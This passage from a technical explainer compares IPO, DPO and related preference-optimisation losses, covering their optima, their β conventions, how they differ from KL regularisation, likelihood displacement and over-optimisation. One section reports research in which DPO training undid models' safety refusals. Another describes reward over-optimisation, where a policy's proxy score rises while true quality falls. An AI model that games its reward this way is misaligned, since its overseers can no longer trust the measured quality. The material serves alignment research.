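
In the loss with win rates, the product is E[ h · ( g(y) − g(y′) ) ]. Because y and y′ are independent, this expands to 2E[ a(y) · g(y) ] − 2E[ a(y) ] · E[ g(y) ]. The average win rate of μ against itself is one half, so the result is again E[ a(y) · (2g(y) − 1) ].

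This proof uses both conditions on the samples, so it does not cover a dataset in which one response in each pair comes from a strong model and the other from a weak one.

The last step uses each recorded comparison in both orders, once as (y_w, y_l) with label 1 and once as (y_l, y_w) with label 0. Reversing the order changes the sign of h, which squaring removes, so the average of the two terms is

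½ · [ ( h − 1/β )² + h² ] = ( h − 1/(2β) )² + 1/(4β²).

The final term is a constant. Dropping it gives the IPO loss:

L(π) = E[ ( h − 1/(2β) )² ], where h is the margin of y_w over y_l.

Using both orders also reduces the variance of the loss. Training needs the same four log-probabilities per pair as DPO, and differs only in replacing the logistic function with a squared distance from a target.

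Tang and colleagues derive IPO another way. They start with a reward model trained by squared error instead of the logistic loss that underlies DPO, and note that its best reward is the average win rate plus a constant. They then replace the reward with β times the log ratio, as DPO does, which gives IPO.

### A unique optimum

Azar and colleagues prove that π* is the loss's only local and global minimum if μ and π_ref give positive probability to the same responses and the search covers only policies that do so too. The loss is quadratic in the policy's logits (the unnormalised scores that a softmax turns into probabilities). It is flat only in the direction that adds the same number to every logit, which doesn't change the policy.

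If the reference model can produce responses that μ never does, many policies can minimise the loss. The theorem also treats each response's logit as free to vary independently, whereas a neural network produces all its logits from shared parameters. The theorem therefore shows that the IPO loss has the right target, but it doesn't show that training a language model will reach it.

### Two responses and mixed labels

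If a prompt has two possible responses, each with probability one half under both μ and the reference model, and every rater prefers the first, then the first response has a win rate of 0.75 against responses drawn from μ. Half the time it beats the second response, and half the time it ties with itself, which counts as half a win. The second response has a win rate of 0.25. The difference of 0.5 gives a margin of 0.5/β, so the first response has probability σ(0.5/β) under the optimal policy.

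IPO's optimum gives the winner a probability of 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1, while DPO's gives it a probability of 1 at all three values. IPO can still produce a nearly deterministic policy, but only if the developer chooses a small β.

When a share p of raters prefers the first response, the difference in win rates is p − 0.5 and IPO's margin is (p − 0.5)/β. DPO's margin is logit(p)/β. The last two columns below show the preferred response's probability at β = 1.

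| Share p | IPO margin | DPO margin | Probability under IPO | Probability under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10/β | 0.41/β | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.30/β | 1.39/β | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.49/β | 4.60/β | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.50/β | infinite | 0.62 | 1 |

The same β restrains the policy much more in IPO than in DPO. When preferences between two responses are nearly evenly split, DPO's margin is about four times as large as IPO's, so IPO at β = 0.025 treats such pairs much like DPO at β = 0.1. Comparing the two methods at one shared value of β is therefore weak evidence of which is better.

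Because the margin is linear in p, IPO is also less sensitive to small samples. Suppose 80 per cent of raters prefer the first response but the dataset has only one label. IPO's fitted margin is 0.5/β if that label favours the first response and −0.5/β if it favours the second. Both values are wrong, but the error is finite, unlike DPO's. Over many such datasets, the fitted margins average 0.3/β, which is the correct value.

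Xu and colleagues obtain the same formula for labels flipped at random. The noise only moves IPO's margin from one finite value to another. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the margin approaches its final value exponentially, at a rate that noise does not change.

### When pairs share responses

The target 1/(2β) applies to each recorded comparison, but a policy cannot always meet every target. In the three-action experiment described above, a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. If the margins of a over b and of b over c were both 1/(2β), the margin of a over c would be 1/β, twice its target. The least-squares solution sets the first two margins to 1/(3β) and the third to 2/(3β).

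With a uniform reference model, the probabilities of a, b and c are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.32 at β = 10, and 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the probability of a is 0.96. Azar and colleagues report the same pattern in training, where strong regularisation kept IPO close to the reference model.

### What happens after a pair reaches its target

The gradient of the IPO loss is

∇L = E[ 2( h − 1/(2β) ) · ( ∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l) ) ].

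The direction of the IPO gradient depends on the sign of h − 1/(2β), as the explicit derivatives in *3D-Properties* (2024) show. When the margin h is below its target of 1/(2β), a training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and when h is above the target, the step lowers it. Pairs share parameters, so an update on one pair can push the margin of another past the target.

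At β = 0.1, IPO's target for the margin h is 5 nats. If updates on other pairs raise a pair's margin to 10 nats, IPO pushes it down as strongly as it pushed it up at the start of training, when h was 0. DPO at the same β would still push the margin up, at about half its initial strength.

IPO's stronger correction could let a few mislabelled or unusual pairs dominate an update. The weight in DPO's gradient never exceeds 1, which limits the influence of any one pair, but IPO's push grows in proportion to the distance from the target. At β = 0.1, IPO pushes five times as hard on a pair with a margin of −20 nats as on one with a margin of zero, whereas DPO's weight rises only from 0.5 to 0.88. Xu and colleagues propose capping the push beyond a certain distance, which amounts to using a Huber loss that is squared near the target and linear further away. The cap limits each pair's influence while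 keeping the finite target.

### The four-action example

Azar and colleagues also compared the two methods on preferences that no single reward can explain. Each entry below is the probability that the response in the row beats the one in the column. The final column is the row's average when μ produces all four responses equally often.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
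| y1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Preferences among the first three responses form a cycle, and y4 beats each of them 75 per cent of the time. Azar and colleagues report that, with a uniform reference model and β = 0.1, the policy trained with IPO chose y4, while the one trained with DPO chose y1. They attribute the DPO result to y1's 99 per cent win rate against y2, which is inflated when converted to log-odds.

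IPO's choice follows from the table, since its closed form with uniform sampling gives y4 a probability of 0.78 and y1 only 0.12. The table doesn't account for the reported DPO choice, because y4 has the higher average even when log-odds replace probabilities (0.82 against 0.60 for y1).

A more general result also rules it out. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, derive the condition that DPO's optimum must satisfy when preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. The preference probabilities implied by the DPO policy must reproduce each response's average win rate against μ, though they need not match the true probability for each pair. A response's implied win rate rises with its implicit reward, so DPO's implicit rewards rank the responses by average win rate, as IPO does. With a uniform reference model, both methods must then give the highest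 probability to the same response, here y4. The reported difference may come from a different table or from a training run that had not converged.

The concern about log-odds does apply to ΨPO with the log-odds as Ψ, which is not equivalent to DPO when preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. If μ produced y2 about 40 per cent of the time and the other three responses equally often, that objective would choose y1 because y1 beats y2 by such a large margin, while IPO would still choose y4. Given the same comparisons, enough labels and a fully flexible policy, IPO and the DPO loss favour the same response most relative to the reference model, but they differ in how far they move from that model.

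### One target for every pair

Critics object that IPO treats every recorded preference alike. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) compares IPO's target, βh = 0.5, with the true reward gap. IPO exaggerates the preference if the true gap is smaller than 0.5 and dampens it if the gap is larger. *C2-DPO* (2025) expresses the same target as a probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, IPO fits every pair as though σ(0.5), or 62 per cent, of raters preferred the winner.

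If raters split 55 to 45 on a pair, the true gap is 0.20, and IPO's target is two and a half times that gap. If they split 95 to 5, the true gap is 2.94, and the target is about a sixth of that gap.

This criticism is correct for a dataset with one label per pair and a policy flexible enough to fit each pair separately. It does not apply to a pair with many labels, because the minority votes reduce the margin to (p − 0.5)/β. IPO then gives the 95 per cent preference a margin nine times as large as the 55 per cent one. Similar pairs on different prompts can have the same effect if the model's shared parameters lead it to treat those pairs alike.

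When a pair has only one label, the label does not show whether the choice was close or clear, and DPO drives the margin towards infinity in both cases. Telling them apart requires outside information, which several methods supply. Rho trains a reward model to estimate each pair's reward gap, then reweights the DPO loss accordingly. DPO with an offset, described in *AMaPO* (2025), takes each pair's required margin from the difference between two reward scores. The method of Fisch and colleagues, described above, amounts to IPO with an estimated target for each pair. All of these methods bring back the separate reward model that DPO and IPO removed.

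Rho's own method also amplifies small gaps and dampens large ones, because its target is the estimated gap multiplied by a factor that is above 1 for small gaps and below 1 for large ones. The disagreement is therefore over whether the target should depend on the gap at all. In Rho's summarisation test on a 7-billion-parameter model, IPO lost to this method by a wider margin than DPO did.

A fixed target can also leave a pair in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can have zero IPO loss on a pair and still favour the rejected response. This happens when the reference model favours that response by more than 1/(2β) nats. At β = 0.1, the threshold is 5 nats, which is small for long text. If the preferred response is 20 tokens longer and each extra token lowers its log-probability by 1 nat, the reference model favours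 the shorter response by 20 nats, and IPO can reverse the order only if β is below 0.025.

RLHF's penalty has the same effect by design, so developers should not judge an IPO policy by how often it gives the preferred response the higher probability. A low rate may only mean that the penalty is working.

### Dependence on which responses were sampled

IPO measures a response by its win rate against μ, so changing μ changes the optimum even if raters' preferences stay the same. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any fixed choice of μ, there are preferences under which one response beats every other by majority vote but IPO does not rank it first.

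In an example from Chen and colleagues, μ samples responses A, B and C equally often. A beats both B and C with probability 0.58, and B beats C with probability 0.92. A wins both of its comparisons, but its average win rate is 0.56 and B's is 0.61, so IPO moves more probability to B. A would come first if C made up only a tenth of the samples and A and B were equally common. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever such a majority winner exists, some sampling distribution puts it first, for example one that mostly produces the winner. However, developers do not know the winner in advance and would have to estimate it from earlier comparisons.

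Sampling can also change the ranking when preferences contain no cycle. In another of their examples, the best of K responses can rank anywhere from first to second-last, depending on μ.

IPO preserves the order under a stronger condition, which Chen and colleagues call strong transitivity: the further apart two responses are in the ranking, the more reliably the better one wins. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition. Even then, μ affects the size of IPO's margins. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 3, 2 and 0. Against either A or B, A's win rate exceeds B's by 0.23. Against C, which both beat easily, the difference is only 0.07. At β = 0.1, the margin between A and B is 2.3 nats if μ produces almost only A and B, and 0.7 nats if it produces almost only C. DPO's margin is 10 nats in both cases.

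DPO has this advantage only when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO's optimum also depends on μ for all other preferences. Real preferences rarely fit the model exactly, so both methods usually have this problem, but IPO has it even when the fit is exact. The effect of IPO's β therefore varies across datasets. Comparisons against weak responses shrink the measured differences among good ones, so a β tuned on such data may be too small for a dataset of closely matched, high-quality responses.

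Calandriello and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the original IPO paper, removed the dependence on a fixed μ by drawing both responses from the current policy. The condition for the optimum becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( p*(y ≻ π)/β ),

with the policy on both sides. They show that its solution is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, each rewarded for winning comparisons and penalised for its KL divergence from the reference model. Neither policy can do better by changing alone. This version is no longer offline, because it needs fresh responses and a preference model to label them throughout training.

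Repeating offline IPO in rounds, with each new policy generating the next dataset, does not automatically fix the problem either. Chen and colleagues prove that when preferences among three responses form a perfect cycle, the reference model is fixed and all samples come from the latest policy, the policy can oscillate indefinitely if β is too small. The threshold for β is about 0.29 when the majorities in the cycle are nearly unanimous. A larger β, or mixing in responses from a fixed source, restores convergence.

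### Different conventions for β

Published versions of the IPO loss use different scales, so copying β from one paper into another paper's code can change the target. The last column shows the target at β = 0.1.

| Source | Loss for one pair | Target margin | Target at β = 0.1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues | (h − 1/(2β))² | 1/(2β) | 5 |
| Winata and colleagues | (βh − 1/2)² | 1/(2β) | 5 |
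| Tang and colleagues | (βh − 1)² | 1/β | 10 |
| Raheja and Pochhi | (βh − 1)² | 1/β | 10 |
| Chen and colleagues | (h − β/2)² | β/2 | 0.05 |

Chen and colleagues use β for the inverse of the regularisation strength, so a larger value means a weaker penalty. The first two losses in the table have the same minimum, but the second is the first multiplied by β². At β = 0.1 its gradients are 100 times smaller, which matters much less for Adam than for plain gradient descent because Adam rescales its steps. Raheja and Pochhi use Ψ for the loss function applied to βh, whereas in the original ΨPO objective Ψ transforms the preference probability.

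Software can also differ in whether it averages or sums log-probabilities over the tokens of each response. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a widely used preference-training library, describes an IPO option that averages them, while the library's DPO loss sums them. The derivation above uses the probability of the whole response, which corresponds to the sum. With averaging, a target of 5 nats becomes 5 nats per token, or a total margin of 500 nats for two responses of 100 tokens each. A β chosen for the summed version would therefore be far too small for the averaged one.

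## What the offline losses hold fixed, and how it differs from KL divergence

IPO has a single best policy only if the dataset covers every response that the reference model can produce. Real datasets usually contain two responses per prompt, a tiny fraction of those possible. DPO and IPO control the margin between those two responses, but a policy can meet any target margin exactly and still move most of its probability to text outside the dataset. This would raise the KL divergence, because it averages over everything the policy generates.

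### Two policies with the same margin

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, each with probability one third under the reference model. The dataset compares only the first two, and the first always wins. At β = 1, IPO's target margin is 0.5 nats, so the first response should be 1.65 times as likely as the second. Both policies below meet that target.

| | First | Second | Third | Margin (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
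|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.415 | 0.252 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Policy B | 0.0062 | 0.0038 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.04 |

A and B have the same IPO loss, but B's KL divergence is close to the maximum of 1.10 nats for this prompt. B produces the preferred response about once in 160 attempts.

Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, explain why this happens. Multiplying the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same number leaves the margin unchanged, so neither DPO nor IPO has a unique optimum when the data impose too few constraints. Calandriello and colleagues similarly point out that if the behaviour policy never produces some response, the DPO loss has infinitely many solutions, including some that give every response in the dataset an arbitrarily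 small probability.

The objective from which Azar and colleagues derived IPO would rule out policy B. Against the two responses in the dataset, the first has an average win rate of 0.75 and the second 0.25. The third response's win rate is unknown but must lie between 0 and 1, so with β = 1 the closed form gives it a probability between 0.23 and 0.44. The KL penalty in the objective sets those limits, and they disappear when the loss uses only the margin between the first two responses.

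Tang and colleagues prove that minimising any loss of this type gives the RLHF optimum for a reward function that minimises the same loss. Policy B is consistent with their theorem because it is the RLHF optimum for a reward function that scores the third response about 5 points above the first, and no comparison in the dataset contradicts that gap.

Training does not have to end at policy B. If each response has its own parameter, as in the three-action experiments, the third response's parameter receives no gradient, so training from the reference model ends at about (0.42, 0.25, 0.33), close to policy A. In a language model, however, an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of other responses, and the loss does not reverse those changes.

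Song and colleagues use a similar three-response example to prove that DPO's KL divergence can be infinite. In their example, the reference model can produce only the first two responses. Suppose DPO's implicit rewards for both are 0.01 too low. At β = 0.1, each response then has about 90 per cent of its optimal probability, and the missing 10 per cent can go to the third response, which makes the divergence infinite. They prove a similar result for IPO.

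A real language model gives every string some probability, so its KL divergence stays finite but can still be very large. A particular string of 100 random tokens might have probability e^(−1000) under the reference model. Moving 10 per cent of the policy's probability to that string would add roughly 100 nats. By contrast, Song and colleagues prove that if a learned reward always lies between −R and R, the RLHF optimum has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β, which is 20 nats for R = 1 and β = 0.1.

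### Offline losses as functions of the margin

Tang and colleagues analyse what the offline losses regularise by treating preference learning as binary classification. The task is to predict which of two responses the rater chose, and βh is the classifier's score. Counting wrong predictions gives no useful gradient, so classifiers minimise a more gradual function f instead. The offline loss becomes

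L(π) = E[ f(βh) ].

The function f must slope downwards at zero so that training starts by raising the margin. DPO uses the logistic loss, IPO uses the squared loss, and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), another offline method, uses the hinge loss. (Calandriello and colleagues note that a later refinement of SLiC added the reference model to its loss.) The other three losses that Tang and colleagues tried in the three-action experiment have the same form.

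To see what these losses have in common, they approximate f by a quadratic around h = 0, where training starts:

E[ f(βh) ] ≈ f(0) + f′(0) · β · E[h] + ½ · f″(0) · β² · E[h²].

Since f′(0) is negative, the term in E[h] favours the preferred response. The term in E[h²] penalises changes in either direction to the log-odds of a dataset pair. The losses use this offline penalty, ½E[h²], in place of the KL divergence. Its strength relative to the preference term depends on β and on the ratio of f″(0) to −f′(0). The table below lists this ratio for each loss, with z = βh.

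| Loss | f(z) | Ratio at z = 0 | Behaviour at large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.5 | Keeps falling |
| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | 1 | Rises |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | 0 | Flat |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | 1 | Keeps falling |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | 1 | Flat |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | 0.5 | Keeps falling |

Near the reference model, DPO therefore behaves like IPO with half the β. In the original IPO convention, whose target margin is half as large, DPO behaves like IPO with a quarter of the β. The same factor of four appeared above for pairs on which raters are almost evenly split.

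The quadratic approximation is accurate only when βh is small. For DPO at βh = 1, it gives 0.318, and the true loss is 0.313. The quadratic reaches its minimum at βh = 2 and then rises, while the true loss keeps falling. At β = 0.1, that minimum corresponds to a margin of 20 nats, beyond which DPO has nothing resembling a quadratic penalty. The hinge loss has no quadratic term even near h = 0, and restrains the policy only because its gradient becomes zero once the margin reaches the target.

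A loss's behaviour at large margins therefore matters as well as its shape near zero. The exponential loss has the same ratio as IPO but, like DPO's loss, never stops falling. When Tang and colleagues measured the median KL divergence during training at large β, the squared and truncated quadratic losses kept the policy closest to the reference model, followed by the hinge loss. The exponential loss restrained it about as weakly as the logistic and Savage losses. At small β, the choice of loss made little difference. Calandriello and colleagues saw a similar pattern in versions of DPO and IPO that train on fresh samples. The two performed alike at small β, but IPO's performance fell much faster as β increased.

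### When the offline penalty matches the KL penalty

The offline penalty and the KL divergence are both computed from the log ratio. Let a(y) be the log ratio of response y, so that h = a(y) − a(y′). If y and y′ are independent samples from the same distribution, ½E[h²] is the variance of the log ratio under that distribution. The KL divergence is the mean of the log ratio under the policy.

Tang and colleagues compare the gradients of the two quantities. The gradient of the KL divergence is

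∇KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = E[ a(y) · ∇log π(y) ], with y drawn from π.

For the offline penalty, holding the sampling distribution fixed and expanding the product gives

∇ ½E[h²] = 2E[ a(y) · ∇log π(y) ] − 2E[ a(y) ] · E[ ∇log π(y) ].

If both responses come from the current policy, E[∇log π(y)] is zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to one. The remaining term is twice the gradient of the KL divergence. (Tang and colleagues omit the factor of two, which changes only the penalty's strength.) The squared penalty therefore acts exactly like a KL penalty when the responses are fresh samples from the policy, but with a fixed dataset it does so only while the policy stays close to the distribution that produced the data.

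Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, assume that the responses came from the reference model, so −E[a(y)] is the forward KL divergence, which is never negative. The last term in the equation then lowers the log-probability of winning and losing responses alike, and its effect grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. They conclude that the offline penalty moves probability to responses outside the data.

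That conclusion is too strong, because the other term pushes the opposite way by the same amount on average. Together, the two terms multiply ∇log π(y) by a(y) minus its mean, which averages to zero. The penalty makes the log ratios of the dataset's responses more equal without moving them up or down as a group. It therefore neither directly causes a shared fall in probability nor corrects one. In the three-response example, the penalty ½h² is 0.125 for both policy A and policy B.

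When the offline penalty is zero, the policy's probabilities for the responses the behaviour policy can produce equal the reference model's multiplied by a single shared factor. That factor must be 1 if the behaviour policy covers every possible response, but otherwise it can take other values. Tang and colleagues write that the policy matches the reference model on these responses whenever the penalty is zero, but this is guaranteed only with full coverage.

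### How well one tracks the other in practice

Tang and colleagues built a counterexample in which reducing the offline penalty does not reduce the KL divergence. The reference distribution is a mixture of three bell curves centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, and the policy is the same mixture shifted by c. The dataset comes from three narrower bell curves at randomly chosen positions. Both the penalty and the KL divergence are zero at c = 0, but the penalty also has local minima at values of c far from zero, where gradient descent could settle while the KL divergence remained large. They needed no more than five random draws to find such a case.

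A policy with one parameter has few ways out of a local minimum, so this example is weak evidence of how often language models get stuck in one. Fine-tuning also starts at the reference model, where the penalty and the KL divergence agree.

In a more realistic test, Tang and colleagues trained a summarisation model with about 700 million parameters for 20,000 steps at several values of β, and recorded the penalty and the KL divergence during training. With IPO's loss, the two rose together when β was large, but when β was small, the penalty grew quickly and the relationship became much less clear. The other losses gave similar results, although the KL divergence varied slightly more under DPO's loss.

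In the range where the two moved together, the KL divergence rose from about 0.3 to 32 nats and the offline penalty from about 0.03 to 3.2. Both grew about a hundredfold, so the penalty was a fairly good guide to relative changes within this range. Tang and colleagues describe the variation in KL divergence as an order of magnitude larger and warn that small changes in the penalty can produce much bigger changes in the divergence, which is true in absolute terms.

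For a small change in the policy, with pairs drawn from the policy itself, the penalty would be about twice the KL divergence, but at the lower end of the range it was only a tenth of the KL divergence. If they measured both quantities per response, the model had probably moved much further on its own summaries than on those in the dataset.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

Because the losses depend only on the margin, they can fall while both responses become less likely, provided the rejected response's log-probability falls faster. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses. The lost probability must go to other text, and they call the displacement benign if that text is as good as the preferred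 response and catastrophic if it is much worse.

Earlier work had attributed the fall in the preferred answer's probability to limited model capacity, the initial supervised fine-tuning, or interactions among many examples and tokens. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. The prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a given statement. They repeated each experiment with ten randomly chosen prompts and recorded the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training.

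| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Preferred word's probability | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

In the third row, the probability went to another spelling of the same answer, which is harmless. In the other rows, some of it went to words with a different or opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues found similar results with IPO, and with models that had not had supervised fine-tuning. IPO's finite target limits how far apart the two responses move but does not determine where the rest of the probability goes.

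Their explanation starts with the last step of a language model's calculation. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers called the hidden embedding. Each word in the vocabulary has its own list, called the unembedding, and a word's score is the inner product of the two lists. Training on a pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred word's unembedding minus the rejected word's, so scores rise most for words whose unembeddings align best with this difference.

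Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can raise the score of "Yes". In a simplified example, suppose each word has two numbers, the first for how negative it is and the second for how common it is as an answer. "Never" is (3, 0), "No" is (2, 1) and "Yes" is (−2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1). Moving the hidden embedding one step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −3, of "No" by −1 and of "Yes" by +3. The margin of "No" over "Never" rises by 2, as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains the most. "Never" is more strongly negative than "No", so the step moves the embedding away from negative words, including "No".

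For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure from the hidden embeddings at each token. They add up the embeddings for each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. They call the result the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, and a high score predicts more displacement.

To test the score, they trained models with DPO on groups of 512 pairs from the public preference dataset UltraFeedback. Groups with higher scores showed larger falls in the preferred responses' log-probability, in exactly the predicted order. In the low-scoring groups, the preferred responses became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement, which counts against a simple reading of the bag-of-words example from Fisch and colleagues, in which pairs that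 differ by only a few words show the most displacement. The relevant similarity is in the model's internal representation.

### From refusals to compliance

Likelihood displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a separate judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. The researchers marked refusals as preferred over other responses, and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same kind. For over 70 per cent of prompts, both responses were refusals.

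After DPO training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The training data contained no competing goal such as helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the result. The rate also fell when the models were trained only on refusal pairs or only on non-refusal pairs.

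With only two samples per prompt, the data lacked almost every possible response, including many that complied with the request. The usual cause of poor coverage, data from a different source, did not apply here because the behaviour policy was the reference model itself.

Displacement can also be useful. Song and colleagues describe a policy with three responses whose features lie on a line, with the second halfway between the other two. The policy can shift probability only towards one end or the other. Suppose the dataset contains only a preference for the second response over the first. A margin of 1 nat changes the probabilities from one third each to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The preferred response has become less likely, but if quality improves along the line, the update has correctly moved most of the probability to the best response, the third. If the third response is bad, the same update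 does harm, yet the loss is the same in both cases.

Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, where DPO has worked well. A fall in the preferred response's probability is therefore a reason to inspect what the model now writes, but it does not prove that training has failed.

### Sampling from the policy

The online version of IPO described earlier draws its pairs from the current policy, which restores the exact link between the squared penalty and the KL penalty. Calandriello and colleagues prove that its average update equals the update from maximising the difference between the win rate against a copy of the policy and β times the true KL divergence.

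The result does not hold for DPO in the same form. With two possible responses, online DPO and online IPO have the same solution only if raters are evenly split. But if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the RLHF optimum is a stationary point of online DPO.

Calandriello and colleagues found that online DPO and online IPO both clearly outperformed their offline versions at summarisation, but they caution that the setting strongly favoured online methods because the starting model could already write good summaries. Among the online methods, a PaLM 2 judge preferred IPO's summaries to DPO's 61 per cent of the time and to those from ordinary reinforcement learning 79 per cent of the time. The 79 per cent figure probably overstates IPO's advantage, since they chose IPO's best checkpoint by comparing it against that same reinforcement learning model.

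Online IPO needs a preference model, which offline methods were meant to avoid. Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) needs fresh responses but no labels for them. It applies the DPO loss to the fixed dataset and adds a KL penalty estimated from the policy's own samples. Song and colleagues, who proposed HyPO, compared it with DPO on summarising Reddit posts, using three random seeds. The win rates in the table come from GPT-4.

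| Model size | Method | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5 |

The fall in KL divergence is many times larger than the variation between seeds. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where the standard deviation was about 2.5 percentage points for both methods. Over five passes through the data with the larger model, HyPO also limited the drift that continued under DPO. These results are direct evidence that DPO's own loss controls KL divergence only loosely, since adding an explicit penalty reduced it substantially without lowering quality.

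On a chat model with 8 billion parameters, DPO reduced the average score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO also scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following. However, HyPO takes extra time because it generates text at every step.

### Reweighting the fixed dataset

Importance sampling tries to get the benefit of fresh samples without generating any. It estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another by giving each sample a weight equal to the ratio of its two probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues multiply the DPO loss on each pair by

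w = ( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) · ( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ),

and cap the weight so that a few pairs cannot dominate training. Without the cap, and if the policy and the reference model can produce the same responses, the weighted penalty has the same gradient as the KL divergence, up to a constant factor.

They checked this on a problem with four responses and known rewards. At large β, the gradient of the ordinary offline penalty pointed in nearly the same direction as the KL gradient. As β fell and the policy moved further from the reference policy, the two gradients became less aligned and could point in opposing directions. The gradient of the weighted penalty stayed closely aligned with the KL gradient throughout.

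With a language model, the weights work differently. Once both responses in a pair become unlikely, the pair's weight is close to zero and it stops affecting training. For policy B in the three-response example, the weight is about 0.0002. The method would have slowed training before the policy reached that point, but it could not bring the policy back, because the third response is still missing from the data. Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping and report that the average probability ratio fell during training.

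Their experiments fit this account. On a summarisation task with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and β = 0.01, the weighted method's KL divergence levelled off at about 30 nats, well below ordinary DPO's. At β = 0.1, the weighted method let the policy move further from the reference model than the other methods, and achieved a higher win rate. The weights therefore do more than strengthen the penalty, since a stronger penalty would have reduced the divergence at both settings. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 chose the weighted method's responses over the dataset's preferred ones 74 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for DPO's.

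### Adding a likelihood term

A simpler remedy is to add a supervised fine-tuning term, −log π(y_w|x), to the loss. This term rewards the policy for giving the preferred response a high probability. It is 0.9 for policy A and 5.1 for policy B, so the two policies no longer have the same total loss.

Jiang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a related term, the average log-probability the policy assigns to the reference model's training data. Computing it requires no samples from the policy, and the reference model can be dropped from memory. If those data represent the reference model well, the term amounts to a penalty on the forward KL divergence.

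The forward KL divergence, however, rises little when a policy moves some probability to new text. If a policy moves 10 per cent of its probability to the random string described earlier and scales down everything else equally, the forward divergence rises by about 0.1 nats, while the reverse divergence rises by roughly 100. A likelihood term can therefore prevent a collapse like policy B's without keeping the reverse KL divergence small.

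The evidence for likelihood terms is mixed. In the refusal experiments, adding one prevented the fall in refusal rates. In the summarisation experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, DPO with such a term still drifted far from the reference model at β = 0.01 and lost quality as training continued. On their dialogue dataset, DPO with the term had a win rate of 66.5 per cent as judged by GPT-4, lower than plain DPO's.

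Razin and colleagues found that filtering the data raised refusal rates more than the likelihood term did. They kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores and trained with the ordinary DPO loss. The filter mostly removed pairs in which both responses were refusals or neither was. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell when they kept more than that.

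## Over-optimisation and the case that KL is too weak

A policy has to drift from its reference model to improve, but over-optimisation begins when further drift makes its responses worse. This differs from overfitting, in which the policy matches a finite set of labels too closely. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, trace over-optimisation to responses missing from the dataset. When the policy starts producing them, the data provide no evidence of their quality.

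More labels on the same pairs would reduce overfitting but would do little about over-optimisation if the policy has moved to text that nobody has rated. Both problems can occur in the same run, and a falling win rate does not show which one caused it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented over-optimisation in RLHF in 2023. As the policy drifted, its score from the learned reward model kept rising while its true quality levelled off or fell. DPO and IPO have no separate reward model to exploit, so it was unclear whether they would also over-optimise.

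### Quality rises and then falls

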